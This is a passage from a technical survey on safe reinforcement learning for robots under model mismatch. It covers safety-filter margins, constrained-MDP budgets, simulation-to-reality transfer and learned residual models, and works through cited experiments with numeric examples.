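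A robot can fail under a filter for reasons other than the margin. In a further test, Emam and colleagues moved the trained wheeled robots to 200 new obstacle layouts. Both versions tested had the robust filter, but the standard version reached the goal in only 17% of the layouts, while a version that learned the value of reaching the goal separately from the training obstacles succeeded in 63%. The standard version had learned to assign low values to the places where the training obstacles stood, and it avoided those places even when they were clear.

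Another way to reduce the margin is to estimate the error while the robot moves. *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2022) uses a disturbance observer, which infers the current error from the difference between predicted and measured motion. The margin then only has to cover the error in the estimate. If the observer estimates a push of 0.1 metres per second to within 0.02, the robot in the earlier example can stop within 4 centimetres of the wall. In simulations of a wheeled robot and a quadrotor, Cheng and colleagues report fewer violations than with a CBF method that learned its model with Gaussian processes.

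### ATACOM's bound on violations

ATACOM includes no margin by default, but it has a guarantee for bounded errors. Liu and colleagues measure the distance from the constraint manifold by $c = k(s) + \mu$, which is zero while the robot is safe. With an error of size at most $\omega$ and constraint gradients of size at most $\eta_J$, they show that $V = \tfrac{1}{2}\|c\|^2$ changes at a rate of

$$\dot V \le -\lambda\,\|c\|^2 + \eta_J\,\omega\,\|c\|$$

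The first term comes from the contraction term, which pulls the robot back, and the second from the error, which pushes it out. The pull is stronger whenever $\|c\|$ exceeds $\eta_J\omega/\lambda$, so the violation shrinks until it is no larger than

$$\frac{\eta_J\,\omega}{\lambda}$$

Control theorists call this property input-to-state stability. For $\omega = 0.1$ metres per second and a gradient of size 1, the largest lasting violation is 10 centimetres with $\lambda = 1$ per second and 1 centimetre with $\lambda = 10$. The violation of $(v-\hat v)/\lambda$ for an underestimated obstacle speed is a special case.

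The robust CBF condition prevents violations but keeps the robot out of some space near the boundary, while this theorem only bounds the size of violations. Moving ATACOM's constraint inwards by $\eta_J\omega/\lambda$ would also keep the robot on the safe side of the original boundary, but when the model is exact, the robot could not use a strip of that width inside it.

Real controllers act in discrete steps, which limits how far increasing $\lambda$ can shrink the violation and the margin. At 50 decisions per second, a contraction term with $\lambda = 50$ removes the whole violation in one step. With $\lambda$ above 100, each correction overshoots by more than the violation it corrects. The guarantee also applies only near the safe set. At the centre of a round obstacle, for instance, the contraction term vanishes because no direction leads out faster than another.

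The theorem also assumes that the robot can perform an action that cancels the drift. Liu and colleagues note that their condition on the constraint gradients guarantees such an action only if the motors have no limits. An overestimated speed limit breaks the assumption. If the model allows 1.5 metres per second and the robot can reach only 1, a command at the assumed limit produces an error of 0.5, even if the designer set $\omega$ to 0.1.

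The consequences depend on what the robot can still do. In the two-joint example, the first joint could still pull the arm back, so the violation was larger but still bounded. But if an obstacle approaches faster than the robot can retreat, a larger $\lambda$ does not help, because it raises the commanded speed but not the robot's maximum speed.

The quadrotor comparison in which ATACOM was safer than CBF filters also tested both methods under disturbances. The drone had to follow a moving target, both in an ideal simulator and with random noise that disturbed its movement in all three directions. Liu and colleagues plot the final policy's return and the share of safe episodes during training but don't report the numerical values.

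The noise came from a normal distribution, which is unbounded, so the theorem does not strictly cover the test. Both methods also used constraints designed by hand to be somewhat cautious. The height constraint, for example, added a multiple of the vertical speed to the height, so a climbing drone counted as higher than it was. Since Liu and colleagues describe no robust term in the CBF filters, the test does not show how ATACOM compares with a CBF filter that has a margin for the noise.

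A margin can reduce the return in this task without causing outright failure. At each step the drone earned a reward of $\exp(-10\,d^2)$, where $d$ is its distance from the target in metres. If a margin kept it 10 centimetres away, it would earn 90% of the maximum reward, compared with 41% at 30 centimetres and 8% at 50 centimetres.

### Margins that grow along a plan

A predictive safety filter checks a proposed action by looking for a safe plan that begins with it. The filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) searches for a sequence of actions that obeys the constraints for $N$ steps and ends in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Among these plans, the filter chooses the one whose first action is closest to the one proposed. The robot performs that action, and the filter plans again.

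When no new plan exists, the robot follows the rest of the last valid plan and then switches to the terminal controller. This works with an exact model because the robot is where the plan predicted. With model error, the robot may be somewhere else, and following the old plan may take it across the boundary.

Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the constraints more for later steps. The true path lies, with a chosen probability, inside a tube around the planned one. The tube has zero width at the current state, which the robot measures, and widens with each planned step. Its radius $r_i$ at step $i$ follows a simple rule if each step adds an error of at most $w$ and the dynamics multiply earlier errors by $a$:

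$$r_{i+1} = a\,r_i + w, \qquad r_0 = 0$$

For the cart whose model was wrong by 4 millimetres per step, the required margins are:

| Planned step | Errors add up ($a = 1$) | Errors grow by 5% per step ($a = 1.05$) | Feedback removes 10% per step ($a = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 cm | 5.0 cm | 2.6 cm |
| 25 | 10.0 cm | 19.1 cm | 3.7 cm |
| 50 | 20.0 cm | 83.7 cm | 4.0 cm |

The margin at step 50 restricts the robot now, even though it will replan long before that step, because the filter rejects a proposed action unless the whole plan fits inside the tightened constraints. Planning further ahead gives the filter more ways to reach the terminal set but requires wider margins. In a corridor with 15 centimetres of free space on each side, the cart in the first column can plan at most 37 steps ahead.

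Feedback during the plan keeps the tube narrow, as in the last column, but it uses some of the robot's speed. At 50 steps per second, removing 10% of the error per step requires a correcting speed of 5 times the error per second, which reaches 0.2 metres per second when the error is 4 centimetres. A cart with a top speed of 1 metre per second can then plan to use only 0.8 metres per second. For this reason, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits on actions as well as those on states.

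In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) calculate the tube from a group of neural networks that predict the robot's motion. In one dimension, their formula reduces to the rule above plus an allowance for treating curved dynamics as straight over a short distance. That allowance includes the square of the tube's radius, so a wide tube widens faster. Their filter also restricts plans to states and actions on which the networks largely agree. In tests, a simplified version of the filter made exploration much safer than earlier filters based on neural networks did, while performance stayed level with that of ordinary model-based learning. A growing margin therefore does not have to reduce return much if the predictions are good and the task leaves some room for the margin.

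In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a predictive filter with no tightening as a baseline on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The filter's nominal model was a linear approximation of the pole's nonlinear motion, and a simple controller with added noise proposed the actions. When the cart had to hold still and the noise averaged 5, the filter reduced the share of steps with a violation from 78.67% to zero. When the cart had to follow a path that reached the edge of the permitted region, the filter increased that share from 23.31% to 68.08%. At a noise level of 8, the filter's optimisation had no solution in either task.

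Model mismatch is a plausible cause, but it cannot explain every failure, because the same kind of filter also failed at the highest noise level on a simpler system whose linear model was exact. The noise affected only the proposed actions, which the filter can reject, so if the filter started from a feasible state, its previous plan should have remained valid. That failure suggests a problem with the terminal set, the starting states or the solver. Yin and colleagues blame the short planning horizon, which they say let the filter accept actions that gradually led the system into states it could not leave safely.

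Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a way to recover when the real system leaves the states for which a safe plan exists. A second optimisation allows constraint violations at a penalty, so it always has a solution. It tightens the constraints slightly along the plan and guides the system back to states where the original filter works. A narrow margin is then less dangerous, because the robot still has an action when the error is larger than expected, but constraints may still be violated before the system recovers.

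### Measured costs of excess caution

Few experiments vary only the width of a safety margin and measure the effect on the task's success rate. ConDR varied the width in a chase between two aircraft, but that experiment had no learned task whose success could be measured.

The closest measurement of lost success comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested $\beta$ with a robot that drove around a fixed obstacle, although $\beta$ is not a margin for model error. They tried both the exponential form of $\sigma(\mu)$ and a linear one, $\sigma(\mu) = \beta\mu$, and trained 25 agents for each setting. Only the linear function with $\beta = 0.3$ kept the robot from reaching its target in time.

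With that setting, a robot 1 metre from a constraint moves towards it at 29% of the commanded speed, and at 10 centimetres it moves at 3%. The exponential function with the same $\beta$ allows slightly more speed near the boundary and much more in open space. At 5 metres, it allows 96% of the commanded speed, compared with 83% for the linear function. The reward at each step was minus the distance to the target, so settings that slowed the robot lowered its return even when it arrived in time.

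## Training under a cost budget in an inaccurate model

A CMDP method limits the expected total cost of an episode, so it needs no margin at each step. If it trains in a simulator, though, it measures this cost under the nominal model. A policy that stays within a budget of 25 in the simulator may exceed it on the real robot. The designer can allow for this by training with a smaller budget, but has to know how much the expected cost can differ between the simulator and the robot.

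### From model mismatch to a difference in cost

Let $C_p(\pi)$ be the expected discounted cost of a policy $\pi$ under the true dynamics $p$, and $C_q(\pi)$ its expected discounted cost under the nominal model $q$. Suppose that the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, and that $p$ and $q$ differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation. This means that, for any state and action, the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ assign to any set of next states differ by at most $\delta$.

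Consider a run that follows the nominal model for the first $t$ steps and the true dynamics afterwards. With $t = 0$ the whole run is real, and as $t$ grows it becomes entirely simulated. Each increase of $t$ by one replaces a single real transition with a simulated one. Adding up the effects of all these replacements gives an identity that As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use to study the transfer from simulation to reality:

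$$C_q(\pi) = C_p(\pi) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d_q(s,a)\sum_{s'}\big[q(s'\mid s,a) - p(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the expected future cost from state $s'$ on the real system, and $d_q$ describes how often the policy visits each state and action in the simulator. A cost of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $V$ lies between 0 and that value. A difference of $\delta$ in the probabilities can then change the expectation of $V$ by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, and therefore

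$$|C_q(\pi) - C_p(\pi)| \le \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This is the simulation lemma for cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the bound is 9.9, so the designer has to train with a budget of 15.1 to guarantee a true cost of at most 25. With $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is 99, which is useless because the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100.

The true cost can come close to the lemma's bound. Suppose a walking robot falls with probability 0.001 at each step, cannot get up again, and incurs a cost of 1 at every step on the ground. If its nominal model leaves out falls, the simulated cost is zero, but the true cost is 9.0, which is close to the bound. If the probability of falling is 0.01, the true cost is about 50, twice the budget. But if the robot gets up after a single step, the true cost at a probability of 0.001 is only about 0.1, roughly 90 times lower than when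 it can't get up.

Total variation is also a poor measure for wrong parameters. The cart whose model was off by 4 millimetres per step never lands exactly where a deterministic model predicts, so the total variation is 1, its maximum, however small the error. As and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance instead, which takes into account how far apart the predicted and true states are. If that distance is at most $w$, the costs differ by at most

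$$\frac{\gamma\,L_C\,w}{1-\gamma}$$

where $L_C$ limits how steeply the expected future cost changes with the state. If moving the cart by a metre changes its future cost by at most 10, an error of 4 millimetres per step changes the total by at most 4.0. Near a cliff edge, where a few millimetres decide whether the cart falls, $L_C$ is much larger and the bound may again be useless.

Both bounds limit how far the true cost can be above or below the simulated cost. A policy with a simulated cost of 15.1 and a possible error of 9.9 can have a true cost anywhere from 5.2 to 25. As with a safety margin, tightening the budget only shifts this range down. Narrowing the range requires a more accurate model.

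### The price of a smaller budget

Suppose a fast policy has a return of 100 and a cost of 50, and a slow one has a return of 60 and no cost. If the robot picks one at random before each episode, it can meet a budget of 25 by using the fast policy half the time, for an average return of 80. With a budget of 15.1, it can use the fast policy only 30% of the time, and the return falls to 72. A model with half the error would allow a budget of 20.05 and a return of 76, with the same guarantee.

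The same mixing argument limits the loss in general. Let $\zeta$ be the gap between the budget and the cost of the safest policy, and let $\Delta$ be the amount of tightening. Using the safest policy in a share $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes, and otherwise the best policy for the original budget, meets the tighter budget. The loss is therefore at most

$$\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\,\big(J^* - J_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

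where $J^*$ is the best return under the original budget and $J_{\text{safe}}$ is the return of the safest policy. A small $\zeta$ makes tightening expensive. If even the safest policy costs 18, no policy meets a budget of 15.1, and only a better model or a looser guarantee will help.

The gap $\zeta$ also determines how much more data an agent needs to satisfy a budget strictly than to satisfy it approximately. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives the number of samples for both cases, apart from constants and logarithms. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and an allowed error $\varepsilon$ in the return, they are

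$$\text{approximate: } \frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{strict: } \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

In the approximate case, the policy may also exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$, which makes the problem no harder than learning without a constraint. The strict case requires $H^2/\zeta^2$ times as many samples, or 100 times as many with $H = 100$ steps and a gap of $\zeta = 10$.

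The mixing argument explains this factor. An agent that must not exceed the budget has to tighten it by the estimation error $\Delta$, which can lower its return by up to $\Delta H/\zeta$. To keep this loss within $\varepsilon$, it needs $\Delta \le \varepsilon\zeta/H$. The number of samples required grows with $1/\Delta^2$, which contributes the extra $H^2/\zeta^2$. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) explicitly tightens the constraint by $\varepsilon\zeta/32$, where the reward and the constraint are per-step averages between 0 and 1.

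For discounted problems, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári prove in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) that strict satisfaction takes about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\zeta^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. This is the same formula with $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $H$. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

All these results assume samples from the system on which the policy will run. More samples from a simulator with the wrong friction only make the estimate of the cost in that simulator more precise. Unlimited simulated data can reduce the agent's sampling error to almost zero, but it does not change the 9.9 from the simulation lemma.

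### Robust CMDPs and domain randomisation

Subtracting the same amount from the budget for every policy ignores the fact that some policies are less sensitive to mismatch than others. A robust CMDP instead checks each policy against a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible models:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J_p(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}} C_p(\pi) \le d$$

If the set of models includes the true dynamics, a policy that meets its budget in every model also meets it on the real robot. A policy that avoids slippery areas has nearly the same cost in every model, so this requirement restricts it little. Reducing the budget by the same amount for all policies would restrict it as much as any other.

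Robust CMDPs are difficult to solve, according to As and colleagues, because the worst model for the return may not be the worst for the cost. For a wheeled robot with unknown rolling resistance, the lowest resistance may make it coast into a forbidden area, while the highest slows it down. The algorithm has to find both worst cases again whenever the policy changes.

Domain randomisation is simpler and much more common. The designer chooses a range for each uncertain parameter, such as mass or friction, and trains the policy in many simulators with values drawn from these ranges. Applied to a CMDP, this means maximising the average return while keeping the average cost within the budget:

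$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big] \le d$$

where $\xi$ stands for the parameter values. Suppose a policy costs 45 on a slippery floor, 20 on a normal one and 10 on a rough one. If all three floors are equally common in training, its average cost is 25 and it meets the budget. A real robot on a slippery floor does not benefit from the low cost on the rough one, and it exceeds the budget by 20 for as long as it works there.

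A violation can occur even without this averaging. As and colleagues construct a problem with a single choice between two actions, after which the robot ends up either in a state that brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or in one that brings neither. For instance, the first action might lead to the costly state with probability 0.51 in every simulator but 0.52 in reality, and the second with probability 0.50 in every simulator but 0.51 in reality. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a budget of 50.49, the first action meets the budget exactly in simulation but has a cost of 51.48 in reality. Training on more of these simulators would not help, because they all have the same error.

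SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators disagree. At every step of training, the program takes the current state and action and predicts the next state in $n$ simulators with different parameters. The new cost is

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_j \operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

where $s'_{i,j}$ is component $j$ of the next state in simulator $i$. On a cart that balances a pole, for example, the variance is largest when the pole is nearly upright and the cart pushes hard, because small differences between simulators then decide which way the pole falls. The agent keeps the same budget but has to pay for entering such states.

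If the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the real mismatch, every policy that meets the budget under the new cost also meets it on the real robot. Whether the penalty is large enough depends on $\lambda$, whose theoretical value depends on the unknown true dynamics. In practice, As and colleagues start with a large value and lower it between trials on the real robot until the measured cost is close to the budget. They need no real data for the first trial, but they do need it to reach the final balance between return and cost. The simulators' predictions also differ only through the effects of the parameters that the designer varies, so if every simulator leaves out the same effect, their predictions can match and still be wrong.

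### Tests with changed masses, friction and speeds

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on six simulated tasks under conditions the agent had not met in training. The absolute numbers in the table are in the simulator's units, and the motor gear is the factor that converts a command into force.

| Task | Varied in training | Changed only in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot driving to goals | motor gears | mass up to 5% higher, damping up to 40% lower |
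| Cart swinging up a pole | motor gear | pole length ±0.25 |
| Four-legged robot running | lifting and extending gears | friction up to 0.95 lower, torso density ±300, turning gear from half to double |
| Humanoid walking | hip gears | friction ±0.05, knee gear ±40 |
| Two-legged walker | motor gear | torso length ±0.75 |
| Race car driving to a goal | car parameters, including throttle | added tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics |

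Agents trained on the nominal model alone exceeded the budget on all six tasks, as did agents trained with ordinary domain randomisation. SPiDR stayed within the budget on all six. On the humanoid, the four-legged robot, the walker and the race car, its return was competitive with the best achievable in the test environment. RAMU, an earlier robust method, did about as well as SPiDR on the four tasks with a pole or legs. On the race car, RAMU exceeded the budget and SPiDR performed much better.

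The race car's throttle parameter sets how fast it can drive, so it resembles the assumed top speed in the air hockey experiment. In training, As and colleagues widened its range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policies trained with domain randomisation still broke the constraint in the test. The wider range added both slower and faster cars, whose costs may have offset each other in the average. It also didn't correct for the missing tyre forces, which were the main mismatch.

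Two hardware tests used policies trained only in simulation. In the first, a remote-controlled car drove to a goal past obstacles, and collisions incurred a cost that increased with the car's kinetic energy. In the second, a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot followed speed commands and incurred a cost of 1 for each step on which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range. On both tasks, policies trained with domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the real robots, while those trained with SPiDR stayed within it.

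On the real car, SPiDR's caution helped it achieve a higher return than domain randomisation, because its slower policies stopped at the goal while the faster ones often overshot it. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of return compared with simulation. SPiDR completed every trial, while RAMU followed the commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. However, RAMU had trained in a single nominal simulator, so this comparison shows the benefit of randomisation as well as SPiDR's penalty.

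On the real car, As and colleagues also tested the simulation lemma's simple remedy, which is to train with a lower budget. They trained policies with domain randomisation and budgets of 7.5 and 0. The lower budgets reduced the real cost, but not enough to satisfy the original constraint. With a budget of zero, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. As and colleagues add that a uniform reduction restricts the car as much where the simulator is accurate as where it is not. A budget between 0 and 7.5, or a better training algorithm, might still have worked.

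### Errors that grow along a simulated run

An agent can also learn its nominal model from recorded data and then train on short simulated runs, called rollouts. If the model's error is at most $\delta$ in total variation per step, the distributions of simulated and real states differ by at most $t\delta$ after $t$ steps. For $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is 1% after one step and 5% after five. Longer rollouts therefore give less reliable estimates, but one-step rollouts may miss a collision that the agent can no longer avoid.

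Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, limited these errors in two ways. Their rollouts start from states that the robot has really visited, so the error returns to zero at the start of each one. They also predict only the change in cost from the current policy to the next. If the current policy's cost $C(\pi)$ on the real system is known, the cost of the next policy $\pi'$ satisfies

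$$C(\pi') \le C(\pi) + \text{predicted change} + \frac{4\,\kappa\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \epsilon = \epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big(\epsilon_\pi^2 + 2\,\epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m\big)$$

Here $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest difference between the two policies, $\epsilon_m$ is the largest model error, and $\kappa$ is the value function's largest error in predicting cost over one step. If the policy does not change, $\epsilon$ is zero however bad the model is, because the real cost is already known. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\epsilon_\pi = \epsilon_m = 0.01$, the last term is 11.9. With a perfect model it would still be 4.0, because the agent estimates the new policy's cost from states that the old policy visits.

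The quantities in this bound are hard to measure, so the algorithm uses disagreement between several learned models as a substitute for the model error. It ends each rollout when the accumulated disagreement reaches a limit. On two simulated tasks with a four-legged robot, this gave higher return and better constraint satisfaction than fixed schedules that lengthened rollouts from 3 to 15 or from 5 to 25 steps. With the fixed schedules, the agents' value functions often deteriorated during training, sometimes permanently.

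Using a model also greatly reduced the cost accumulated during training. On a task in which the robot had to run without getting too close to walls, the algorithm accumulated a total cost of 18,000 before it found a policy that met the budget with a return of 2,500. Three model-free methods accumulated between 385,000 and 527,000. The model-based agent kept to the budget slightly less consistently during training, but it needed far fewer steps on the robot.

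*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of rollout length most clearly. Its agents learn from a fixed set of recordings that excludes all unsafe steps. Some recorded states are safe at the moment but lead inevitably to a violation, as when a robot is about to slide into an obstacle when the recording stops. To find these states, the method, PROCO, learns a dynamics model from the recordings and rolls it out from recorded states. It then trains a function that estimates which states make a violation unavoidable. The goal is zero violations rather than a positive cost budget.

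They ran the method with rollouts of one, two and five steps on 17 simulated tasks. In twelve of them, a point-shaped robot or a car moved among hazards. The other five required a robot to travel quickly without exceeding a speed limit. The table gives averages of their results for each group. They scaled the rewards by the lowest and highest in the recordings, divided costs by 10, and counted a cost of at most 1 as safe.

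| Rollout length | Reward, Point and Car | Cost, Point and Car | Reward, velocity tasks | Cost, velocity tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 2 steps | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 5 steps | 0.12 | 6.18 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

With five-step rollouts, the cost on the Point and Car tasks was almost eight times as high as with one step, while on the velocity tasks it hardly changed. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to the learned model's greater accuracy on the velocity tasks. This is plausible, but they did not vary accuracy separately, and the two groups of tasks differ in other ways. A speed limit depends only on the robot's own motion, whereas a collision also depends on where the obstacles are. Each result comes from three training runs, and some vary widely, such as one Car task with an average cost of 6.75 and a standard deviation of 8.33.

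Averaged over all 17 tasks, PROCO did worse with five-step rollouts than with none. Xue and colleagues also tested a version without the dynamics model, which only relabelled the recordings using a cautious rule for what counts as unsafe. Its average cost was 1.27 and its average reward 0.19, compared with 4.41 and 0.15 for five-step rollouts. FISOR, the method to which they added PROCO, had a much higher average reward of 0.50 on its own, but an average cost of 10.70, because it entered unsafe areas to gain reward.

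One-step rollouts are enough partly because PROCO defines danger cautiously. A large language model writes a function that marks states near a violation as unsafe, and the program accepts the function only if it marks between 10% and 30% of the safe recordings. In one task, the real limit was 0.3 metres from a hazard, and the final function used 0.45 metres. When Xue and colleagues removed the instruction to be cautious but kept the dynamics model, the average cost rose from 0.60 to 1.51 and the reward from 0.14 to 0.17. The added caution accounts for part of the method's safety, but most of the improvement over FISOR's average cost of 10.70 remained without it.

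What an agent learns from the rollouts also matters. PROCO uses them only to train its safety estimates and learns the task from the recordings. In a version that used rollouts for everything, model errors lowered the reward from 0.14 to 0.05 but left the cost about the same, at 0.58.

### Training on a simplified robot

Designers sometimes leave part of the robot out of the simulator to make training faster. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) studies a quadrotor whose training model includes its position and velocity but not its rotation. The policy chooses a thrust and a pitch angle, and the simplified quadrotor takes on that angle immediately. The full quadrotor has to rotate first, so a separate controller turns it towards the requested angle.

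The agent trains with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step and a very small budget. If the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at most 0.025, then at most 2.5% of episodes can contain a violation, since each of those episodes has at least one unsafe step. A small budget on average cost therefore limits the share of episodes with a violation, which a budget of 25 does not.

After transfer, the guarantee becomes weaker by an amount that depends on how well the controller follows the policy's requests. Suppose that the average tracking error shrinks by a factor $\alpha$ at each step and grows by at most $\beta$ times the change in the requested angle. Rabiei and colleagues prove that the full quadrotor stays safe for the whole episode with probability at least

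$$1 - p_0 - \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,\big(e_0 + \beta D\big)$$

where $p_0$ is the allowed failure rate in the simplified model, $e_0$ is the initial tracking error, and $D$ is the total change in the requested angle over the episode. The constant $L$ converts a tracking error into a difference in total variation. The proof adds up the mismatch at each step, as for rollouts.

For example, let $p_0 = 0.025$, $L = 0.1$ per radian, $e_0 = 0$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 0.4$ radians. The probability of safety is guaranteed to be at least 93.5% with a fast controller ($\alpha = 0.5$) and at least 77.5% with a slow one ($\alpha = 0.9$). If the requested angle changes by 4 radians in total, the slow controller's bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Smoother requests from the policy make the simplified model more accurate but also make the quadrotor less agile.

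Rabiei and colleagues simulated a quadrotor that had to fly to a goal exactly on the boundary of the safe area, so any horizontal overshoot was a violation. They trained one policy on the simplified model and ran it with many versions of the pitch controller, each from 100 starting states. Violations occurred only when the controller was both slow (a natural frequency of at most 5 radians per second) and poorly damped (a damping ratio of at most 0.6). These controllers also had the largest tracking errors. The others had no failures in 100 flights each, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

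The cost limit used for training in this experiment was looser than the theorem requires. It capped the discounted cost divided by the number of steps at 0.025, which allows many more unsafe steps than capping the total at 0.025 per episode. The absence of failures therefore supports the claim that good tracking preserves safety, but it does not test the probability that the theorem guarantees.

The policy and its nominal model did not change between flights. Better controllers reduced the mismatch by making the quadrotor behave more like the model. Rabiei and colleagues do not report the return after transfer, so it is unclear whether the better controllers also brought the quadrotor to its goal sooner.

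## Learning the model error from data

Rabiei and colleagues reduced the mismatch by making the quadrotor behave more like its model. Designers more often use measurements from the robot to correct the model. A more accurate model needs a smaller safety margin, so the robot can perform better without becoming less safe. However, the correction is reliable only for states and actions similar to those in the data, and a policy that is still learning soon leads the robot to different ones.

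### Keeping the nominal model and learning the rest

Many methods keep the nominal model $\bar f$ and learn only the model mismatch, which they call the residual. After every step, the program subtracts the nominal prediction from the state it measures:

$$d_k = x_{k+1} - \bar f(x_k, u_k)$$

It then fits a statistical model to these differences. For any state and action, that model gives a most likely residual with an uncertainty. The safety filter adds the residual to the nominal prediction and converts the uncertainty into a margin, as in the robust CBF condition. As data arrive, the uncertainty falls, so the margin shrinks.

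Suppose a sloping floor pushes a robot towards a wall at a constant but unknown speed, and each measurement of this speed has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second. The average of $n$ measurements then has a standard deviation of $0.1/\sqrt n$. With a margin of two standard deviations and $\alpha = 1$ per second, the robot stops about 10 centimetres from the wall after 4 measurements, 2 centimetres after 100 and 2 millimetres after 10,000. The first hundred measurements recover most of the lost space. But a real residual varies with the state and the action, so the robot needs data from every region it will use, and collecting that data can be dangerous.

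Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, showed how to collect such data safely. For them, a state is safe if the policy can bring the system back from it to a target, such as a pendulum standing upright. They use a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers $v$, the system approaches the target like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Apart from a small allowance for checking only a grid of states, their condition is

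$$v(\mu(x,u)) + L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x,u) < v(x)$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted next state, $\sigma$ is its uncertainty, $\beta$ sets the level of confidence, and $L_v$ limits how steeply $v$ can change. Suppose $v$ is 1.0 now and the model predicts 0.7. If the uncertainty term is 0.4, the next value could be as high as 1.1, and the action fails the test. Once more data have reduced the term to 0.2, the same action passes.

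The program starts with a policy that is safe in a small region. It picks the action with the most uncertain result among those that keep the system in this region, measures what happens, and updates the model. It then improves the policy and recalculates the region, which grows as the uncertainty falls. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the system never leaves the safe region during learning if the residual is smooth enough for their statistical model.

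They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum with a weak motor. The nominal model used too low a mass and left out friction, so it overestimated the effect of the motor. A policy designed for this model pushed too weakly and could recover the pendulum only from a small range of states. After 50 measurements, the safe region had grown and the policy performed much better. The pendulum never fell during learning. The method is hard to scale because it uses a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, a pendulum with two state variables needs 10,000 grid points, while a quadrotor with twelve needs $10^{24}$.

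### Wrong masses and conformal margins

In 2019, Richard Cheng, Gábor Orosz and colleagues combined CBF filters with model-free reinforcement learning. In *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize that work and some similar methods for assuming that the residual depends only on the state. A wrong mass or motor gain in the model causes an error that also depends on the action.

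A correction that depends only on the state cannot fix an error in a quadrotor's mass, because the resulting prediction error changes with thrust. If the quadrotor has a mass of 1 kilogram but the nominal model assumes 0.8, then at the hover thrust of 9.8 newtons the model predicts that the motors add 12.3 metres per second squared of upward acceleration, when they really add 9.8. The correction can subtract the difference of 2.5. But if the motors then switch off, the corrected model predicts that the quadrotor will accelerate downward at 12.3 metres per second squared, when the real figure is 9.8.

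Zhou and colleagues learn a residual with two parts, one that depends on the state alone and one that multiplies the action. This keeps the dynamics control-affine, so the filter remains a quadratic program. The filter took 0.4 milliseconds per step, about one-seventh of the time it took with a learned residual that lacked this structure.

Their margin comes from conformal prediction, which uses the model's past errors instead of its own uncertainty estimate. In the basic version, the designer records $n$ errors on data not used to fit the model and sorts them from smallest to largest. The margin is the error at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. With 99 errors and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 95th smallest, and a new error from the same source is no larger than the margin with probability at least 95%. This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model gets a wide margin.

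This guarantee requires new errors to resemble the recorded ones, which is rarely true while a policy is changing. Adaptive conformal prediction keeps adjusting the margin instead. In the version that Kushwaha and Biron use, the margin $\rho$ changes after every step:

$$\rho \leftarrow \rho + \gamma_\rho\,(0.95 - m)$$

where $m$ is 1 if the last error was within the margin and 0 if it was not, and $\gamma_\rho$ is a small step size. An error outside the margin widens it 19 times as much as an error inside narrows it, so the margin settles where one error in 20 exceeds it. The rule controls this share only in the long run. The robot can still have many errors outside the margin in a single episode.

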